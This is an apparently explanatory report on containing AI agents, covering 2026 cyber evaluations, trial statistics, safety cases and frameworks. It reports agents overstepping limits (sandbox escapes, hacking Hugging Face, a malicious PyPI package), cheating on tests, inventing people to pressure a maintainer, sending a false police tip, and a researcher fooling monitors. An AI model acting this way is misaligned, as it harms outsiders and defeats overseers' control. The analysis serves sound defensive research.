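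The news article *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

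The test had several limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what ordinary customers could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and had automated defences but no security team. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

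That mistake weakens the result as evidence about hackers breaking in from outside. It matters less for containment, because an agent under test often starts inside its developer's network. A laboratory that connects its sandbox to internal systems gives the agent a similar foothold. The missing security team matters more for a laboratory that relies on monitoring, because Zero Energy can't show whether staff would have noticed the attack in time to stop it.

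### Astra against real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products before Zero Energy results were available for any model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber set, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table also covers Irregular's longer attack scenarios and its puzzles.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
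| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Puzzles: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Puzzles: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Puzzles: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The improvement was modest on the puzzles, because GPT-5.6 Sol already solved most of them, and much larger on the real products. Difficulty is also hard to predict when nobody has planted a flaw, since both models solved a larger share of the "hard" real-product challenges than of the "medium" ones. Evasion hardly improved, which gives some support to using monitoring alongside a boundary.

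Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning products with all their defences in place. In one challenge, Astra got its own code running in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's internal sandboxes. An attack on an ordinary installation would have needed a further step.

In an assessment by OpenAI's experts, however, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the highest capability threshold in its framework and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

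The two assessments may have used different products, budgets and definitions of "hardened". Experts led OpenAI's assessment, and their guidance may also explain some of the difference in results. A laboratory choosing a boundary should give OpenAI's successes more weight than Irregular's failures, because an agent may have failed only because it needed more time or a different target.

The operating system result matters more for containment, because process sandboxes and containers both rely on the host's operating system. It doesn't prove that Astra could escape either one, because a well-configured sandbox leaves an agent fewer ways to attack the system than an ordinary user has. A virtual machine adds another barrier, and OpenAI's published results for Astra don't cover it.

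### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can allow more tokens and attempts, improve the scaffolding and instructions, supply better tools, or remove the model's refusals. Without this effort, a model may score low mainly because the test was poor.

AISI's time horizons can depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit, along with simple scaffolding, so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

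A score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more help under the same conditions. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A failure can understate what a model can do too. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. People may also improve the scaffolding after the test, making an agent more capable without changing the model.

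A test score can overstate how dangerous a model is in practice. The model may have memorised a public solution, the testers may have accidentally given it a head start, or the target may have lacked defences that a real one would have. The agent still succeeded in the test, but these problems limit how far the result applies elsewhere. A laboratory should check whether its own boundary is harder or easier to break than the target in the test.

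Better elicitation can also make the test more dangerous. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may seem weaker than it is. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents internet access for this reason, and that in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. One compromise is to copy useful tools and documentation onto a sealed network before the test. This makes the test less realistic, but slightly underestimating the model's ability is better than letting it attack somebody else's computers.

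### What no successes in 100 trials can prove

Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to break out of its sandbox 100 times, and it never succeeds. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent attempts is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 1%, this happens 37% of the time, so the laboratory can't reasonably rule out a rate of 1%. If p is 3%, it happens just under 5% of the time. Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off, which gives an upper limit of about 3% for p, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when there are no successes in n attempts.

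An escape rate of 3% could be tolerable for an agent that runs once a week in a sandbox with nothing valuable nearby. At 10,000 runs a day, it would mean 300 escapes a day. A hundred trials without an escape aren't enough to rule out a 3% rate, though the true rate could be zero.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate | Possible escapes a day at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2,200 |
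| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Small tests are better at showing that a capability exists than at ruling it out. A single success shows that the true success rate isn't zero. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% on that test, with 95% confidence. Twelve failures would have been consistent, at the same confidence level, with a rate of up to 22%.

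Ruling out rare failures by repetition soon becomes expensive. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 30,000 attempts would cost about $5 million. To establish a limit of 1 in 50,000, as in the earlier example, a laboratory would need about 150,000 attempts without a success, at a cost of about $25 million, and would have to repeat the tests for the next model.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If a broken tool made the agent fail all 100 trials, they provide no more evidence than one trial. The test in this example measures the agent's chance of success when it tries to escape, because the laboratory tells it to try in every trial. An agent at work may hardly ever try, in which case the number of escapes would be far below 300.

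### Arguing that a capability is absent

Repeated tests alone can't establish that an escape is very unlikely, so a laboratory needs to combine them with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one kind, the laboratory argues that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that a model can't break out of a virtual machine during a two-day test. The argument might go like this:

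1. To escape, the agent would have to find a flaw in the virtual machine, exploit a mistake in its configuration, or use a credential or connection that somebody left within reach.
2. For each route, the laboratory has a test that is no harder than the real thing. For example, it gives the agent an older virtual machine with known flaws.
3. The agent fails these tests by a wide margin, even with its refusals removed, good scaffolding and more tokens than it will have in use.
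4. The agent in use will be the same version, with no better tools.
5. The laboratory will repeat the tests before any of this changes.

The argument relies on easier tests because failing an easy task is more informative than failing a hard one. Measuring partial progress also makes failures more informative. An agent that never completes the first of ten steps is probably further from success than one that regularly reaches the ninth, although both score zero. Irregular places markers in its test systems to detect partial progress, including when an agent finds a real flaw but can't turn it into a complete attack.

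The list of routes is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent may find one that the laboratory left out. Zero Energy's designers planted no route and had experts review the network, and two models still found a way through. A boundary can also fail without sophisticated hacking, so a model that fails every difficult puzzle could still get past it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from several AI companies reached real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

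A model that recognises a test might also deliberately perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, or checking whether its results fit those of comparable models, can make this less likely, but neither rules it out.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, but that would not support a strong safety case. The model solved 34 of Irregular's challenges on real products, and AISI thinks more generous test conditions might have changed the Zero Energy result. A safety case of this kind requires the developer to show that the ability is absent, and OpenAI could not do that for Astra. In August 2026, before the final assessment was complete, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the highest level of cyber capability.

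### When a result justifies weaker isolation

A laboratory can reasonably use a weaker boundary if the agent falls far short of escaping that boundary, or an easier one, in tests at least as favourable to the agent as the conditions it will run in. The laboratory should run more trials the more often the agent will be used and the more damage an escape could do. A small, old model that can't exploit even well-known flaws might then run in a container instead of a virtual machine. That result would not justify giving it open internet access or a cloud key, since it could misuse either without escaping.

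A low score from a short test with weak elicitation doesn't justify any change to the agent's isolation, since either a weak model or a strong one could produce it. A high refusal rate doesn't help a laboratory that plans to remove the refusals. If the agent solves everything in the test, the laboratory needs a harder test and, until it has one, should assume that the agent can do more than the score shows. A single escape from the boundary the laboratory intends to use is enough reason to strengthen that boundary. The laboratory should fix the flaw the agent found, then retest the boundary or add a second one, because the agent may find another flaw.

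A developer with a laptop can't run such tests and has to rely on published ones, which seldom cover the laptop's exact sandbox and settings. If an agent scores well, that is a reason to install security updates promptly and to prefer a virtual machine when the laptop holds valuable credentials. A low score doesn't justify running the agent with full permissions, because it can still make mistakes or commit simple thefts without any hacking skill.

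## Propensity and exposure: why skill alone does not set the risk

A high hacking score doesn't mean that an agent will attack anything. The risk also depends on propensity and exposure. Propensity is how likely the agent is to take a harmful action it is capable of. Exposure is the systems, data and credentials it can reach in a given deployment.

In a capability test, the tester tells the agent to attack, while in a propensity test, the tester gives it an ordinary job with an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. An engineer can assess exposure without testing the model, by listing what the agent's environment lets it reach, but that list can be wrong, as it was in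 several incidents in 2026.

### Three equally skilled agents

Suppose three agents can each break out of a developer's sandbox 30% of the time when told to try, so a capability test would give them the same score. The first agent never goes beyond its instructions. The second gets stuck on 50 tasks a year and tries to get past the sandbox in 2% of those cases. The third never oversteps on its own initiative, but it sometimes follows instructions it finds in files and web pages. Twice a year it comes across text telling it to break out, and it obeys half the time.

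The expected number of escapes in a year is

N × q × s

where N is the number of occasions that might prompt an attempt, q is the agent's propensity to try on each occasion, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Exposure affects how much an escape costs. In this table, an escape costs $1,000 on a laptop with nothing valuable on it and $50,000 on one that holds important credentials.

| Agent | N | q | s | Escapes a year | Expected loss, nothing valuable | Expected loss, credentials |
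|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never oversteps | Any | 0% | 30% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Oversteps when blocked | 50 | 2% | 30% | 0.3 | $300 | $15,000 |
| Obeys hostile text | 2 | 50% | 30% | 0.3 | $300 | $15,000 |

The second and third agents are equally risky here, but they need different precautions. If the developer cuts off the web, the third agent might meet hostile text only once in five years, and its escapes would fall to 0.03 a year. But the second agent would get stuck more often, because it could no longer fetch a package or look up an error message. If it got stuck on 100 tasks a year, its escapes would double to 0.6 a year. Strengthening the boundary or removing the credentials would help with both.

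### Who gives the instruction

Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that propensity depends heavily on where an instruction comes from. Prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts, whereas the phishing prompt that an employee pasted in worked 24 out of 25 times. All 25 trials used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general rate for harmful requests from users.

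Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An agent that never oversteps its instructions can still do harm if the request itself is harmful. The first of the three imaginary agents would probably have failed too, because its instructions included sending the file.

Attackers have better odds when they can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Anthropic's result is lower, but rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4%. An attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents each read a poisoned page, about ten would obey it at a 0.1% rate.

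A developer can limit this exposure by restricting what an agent reads, but it can also grow unintentionally. When Anthropic's staff shared the phishing prompt in an internal chat to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Means, motive and opportunity inside AI companies

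METR studied capability, propensity and safeguards together in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies use them. METR assessed whether agents running on these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* groups the evidence under motive, opportunity and means.

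According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and drew heavily on real incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 such incidents. They show that this behaviour has happened repeatedly, but we can't calculate how often it happens without knowing how many runs had no incident.

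A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model to study what opportunities such a model would have. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the software had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models do their hard thinking in written reasoning that a company can monitor, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to do the same.

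METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. The finding is reassuring only if the company investigates, and OpenAI was slow to do so that summer.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a boundary that broke

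The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from hacking tests that OpenAI had isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and the agents were supposed to install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted rather than from public registries. OpenAI says these controls "balanced security and utility", given its understanding of the threat at the time.

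The package service was the weak point because many runs shared it and it had its own internet connection. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and exploited them to get online. They also used the service to leave notes for one another, although most agents were meant to work alone. Copying a vetted set of packages onto each test machine in advance would have given agents neither a way to share notes nor a route to the internet.

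OpenAI knew quite a lot about its models' behaviour. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. Other developers had warnings too. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of Mythos, when told to try to escape, broke out of a sandbox with no internet connection and sent an email.

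OpenAI also had internal warnings. In late May, a team noticed an agent getting unapproved internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI repaired the package service after an outage in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

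The agents were trying to cheat and expected Hugging Face to hold answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that put more reasoning effort into a task were also more likely to take part. The test made N in the formula large by giving persistent agents problems that may have had no solution.

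Even in this setting, the agents' behaviour varied. Some read the messages and refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline, so propensity depended partly on what other agents wrote.

Propensity also depends on the software and instructions around the model. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's set-up could reduce the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. Likewise, good behaviour in a product would be poor evidence of how the model would behave in a laboratory test without the product's protections.

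Monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. After staff recognised the problem on 19 and 20 July, they shut down nearly all work with that family of models within days, but the harm had already happened. The quick shutdown is consistent with METR's view that agents could not withstand an active investigation.

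METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Irregular's tests: a connection left open by mistake

Claude models attacked real systems in four hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner, and didn't have to break a boundary to reach the internet. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access anyway. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

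*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluator Irregular, describes an exercise in which a fictional company turned out to share its name with a real domain. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain. Several of Irregular's customers had such incidents. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that OpenAI's models exploited a real domain in one of Irregular's tests on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

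The Claude models responded differently to signs that they were on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised it was on the real one. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the transcript from earlier points.

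In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a laboratory's test, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database.

Irregular believes the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site had weak security and most leading models could have exploited it. Anthropic took a similar position in July, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after further experiments. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its actions when it was made clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

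Irregular explains why the attacks were possible, and Anthropic explains why they continued. Anthropic's finding gives a laboratory deciding how much to isolate an agent a reason not to rely on the model to notice a missing boundary. Clearer instructions might still help. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the agent could attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

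These failures were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would probably see no failures in 100 runs but could expect about four in 100,000. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

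Like the model, some supervision would have failed by treating the environment as a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment that way, but it flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic says newer monitors that block actions as they happen catch this behaviour reliably. Blocking the network would have worked regardless of what the model wrote about its environment.

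### AISI: open internet on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access, because real attackers have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

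In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The difference is probably real, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. But its size is uncertain because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others to use, later agents found them, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

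The other five models had no incidents in 44 combined runs, but this is also weak evidence of good behaviour. Their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence, and some of them may have lacked the skill to attempt what Mythos 5 did.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

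AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had recent evidence about propensity. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skill. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real people, because this had not seemed necessary.

Impossible tasks explain only part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

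The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught the activity sooner, so AISI is adding such monitoring and tightening network controls.

### How far tests can measure propensity

After its own incidents, Anthropic built simulations that gave models similar opportunities. One was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Others were ordinary coding tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox. The table shows how often each Claude model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, in the hacking exercise, and how often it tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks.

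| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models ranked differently on the sandbox test and the hacking exercise, so no single propensity figure could describe them. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 was about a third as likely as Mythos 5 to act harmfully in the hacking exercise, yet it tried to leave the sandbox more often.

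The coding results are more relevant to a developer with a laptop. They suggest that an agent can try to get around its sandbox during ordinary programming if the sandbox prevents it from finishing the task. But Anthropic designed the tasks to create that conflict, and it doesn't know how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

The rates are uncertain for other reasons too. The software that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that something about the environment was fake, so they might behave better in a real one. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation, so a model's claim that its environment is fake doesn't show that its behaviour is harmless.

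Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Training may be one cause of such differences. None of Anthropic's production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

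Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A propensity test can miss the circumstances that would cause a model to misbehave, just as a capability test can miss skills that nobody thought to test.

### Workarounds on ordinary websites

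In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases that required much less hacking skill. On real websites, some run by US government agencies, Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, reached data protected by a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool.

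IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. The agent needed only the ability to fill in a web form, access to the site and a propensity to submit the tip, so no measure of hacking skill would have identified the danger.

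Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer's incidents. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to protect their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The cases still show a weakness in relying on limits inside a single tool. If the tool blocks a request that the network would allow, an agent may find another way to send it. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

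### Which failures more isolation would have prevented

Cutting off internet access completely would have prevented most of the harm to outsiders, but a stronger boundary around the host machine, such as a virtual machine instead of a container, would have prevented little of it.

| Case | Would a stronger host boundary have prevented it? | Would removing every route to the internet have prevented it? |
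|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face | Probably not, because agents could reach the flawed package service from inside the boundary | Yes for Hugging Face, if the package service had been offline too |
| Irregular's tests | No, because the connection was already open | Yes |
| AISI's tests | No, because no agent tried to break out | Yes, though the tests would have been less realistic |
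| Anthropic's website cases | No, because Claude already had web access | Yes, but not for work that needs live websites |
| Anthropic's phishing exercise | Only if it also kept the credentials out of reach | Yes |

The OpenAI case shows the difference most clearly. Two agents gained control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one of them tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out only by exploiting the package service. Taking that service offline would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI, because agents also gained control of an internal research cluster. Protecting the cluster would have required stronger separation between the test and the company's other systems.

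In Irregular's tests, choosing a higher isolation level on paper would have made no difference, because Anthropic had already specified no internet access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had matched that design. The remedy is to test the actual boundary, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox before every run. Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes also suggests that misconfiguration is a more common problem than models breaking out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside systems, but it does report various misconfigurations that models used.

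If an agent needs the internet, a laboratory can allow only the access its task requires. An agent that has to download tools doesn't need to create accounts or message strangers. Such rules would probably have stopped the false police tip and the worst behaviour in AISI's tests, but they can fail if a permitted service has an unexpected use.

Isolation can also give an agent more occasions to overstep, as it did for the second imaginary agent when its developer cut off the web. In May, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It could not do the task without internet access, so it tried to get online through the package service. To avoid prompting more attempts to cross the boundary, a tester who closes the network should check that the task is still possible and give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

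In the formula, making an agent 100 times less likely to attempt an escape reduces the risk as much as making an attempt 100 times less likely to succeed. The lower propensity is harder to rely on, because it can disappear when someone changes the instructions, the task or the other agents involved. A laboratory that removes a model's usual protections for a test should reduce the model's exposure to compensate. A developer using a finished product keeps those protections, but they didn't stop Claude from sending the credentials when the employee's own prompt asked for them.

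## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

AI companies often decide in advance which test results will require which safeguards. Under such a rule, a company whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have a certain safeguard in place before continuing. That dangerous ability is called a capability threshold. Setting the rule early makes it harder for the company to argue, as a launch date approaches, that it can do without the safeguard.

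METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a similar outline in three early company policies. Each included tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities, a schedule for running them, and conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak. A rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for containment, because a model can escape during training or testing.

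### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft of one developer's credentials falls far below that level, so the thresholds are little help to someone setting up an agent on a laptop.

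The table gives the rules for cybersecurity. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that are useful in real operations | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
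| During development | Security controls | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, then safeguards that meet them |
| Before large-scale use inside the company | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards already due during development |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the Critical risk |

The High column requires safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale" internal deployment, a term the framework doesn't define. A few hundred runs of a hacking test might not qualify, even though a model is most likely to attack its sandbox during such tests.

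OpenAI warned in its framework that a model with High cyber capability that could also work alone for long periods might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But it attached no isolation level to the threshold. It lists "workload isolation" among the security controls for High models, alongside encryption and network controls. Sandboxes and limits on internet access appear in an appendix of examples, which OpenAI says is not a definitive checklist.

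The appendix also allows OpenAI to argue in several ways that misalignment won't cause severe harm. It can argue that the model can't act on its own, has good values, follows instructions, would be caught by oversight, or lacks the permissions to do damage. One of these arguments can be enough for a given danger, so a company could rely on a model's obedience and keep a weak boundary, which would have been a poor choice for the models in the previous section.

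"Canary evaluations", an example in the appendix, deserve wider use. Testers give the model a simpler, more easily exploited version of the company's real controls. If the model gets through, the company has a warning before the real controls are at risk. Unlike a general hacking score, the result concerns the controls the company plans to use.

Both parts of the rule require human judgment. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, weighs all the evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the company's board can reverse it.

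The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for containment, because a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" can't be checked as a numerical limit could be, at least in principle, such as one serious escape in 1,000 years. But as with other limits on AI risk, nobody can yet estimate the rate well.

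### Astra in August 2026

Astra was the first OpenAI model that might fall under the Critical rule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on test results and expert assessments from the previous few days. Until then, OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High for cybersecurity.

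| Date | Judgement about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical capability not ruled out | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Disclosed a two-week training pause, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Final judgement not yet public | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical threshold met | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |

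The pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made in the meantime. OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise. It redesigned its network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which was sensible given the package service's role in the Hugging Face attack.

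The strictest controls applied to Astra and to all cyber-related work. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August because the move was unfinished. Ongoing monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the monitored models.

OpenAI's response is good evidence that thresholds can change what a company does. The company acted on an inconclusive result before finishing its assessment, and accepted delays to its most important product. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons.

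It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the requirement more mildly, as slowing development until the right safeguards are in place. OpenAI could reply that its new controls supplied the missing standard, so it no longer had to halt development. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it did not do so.

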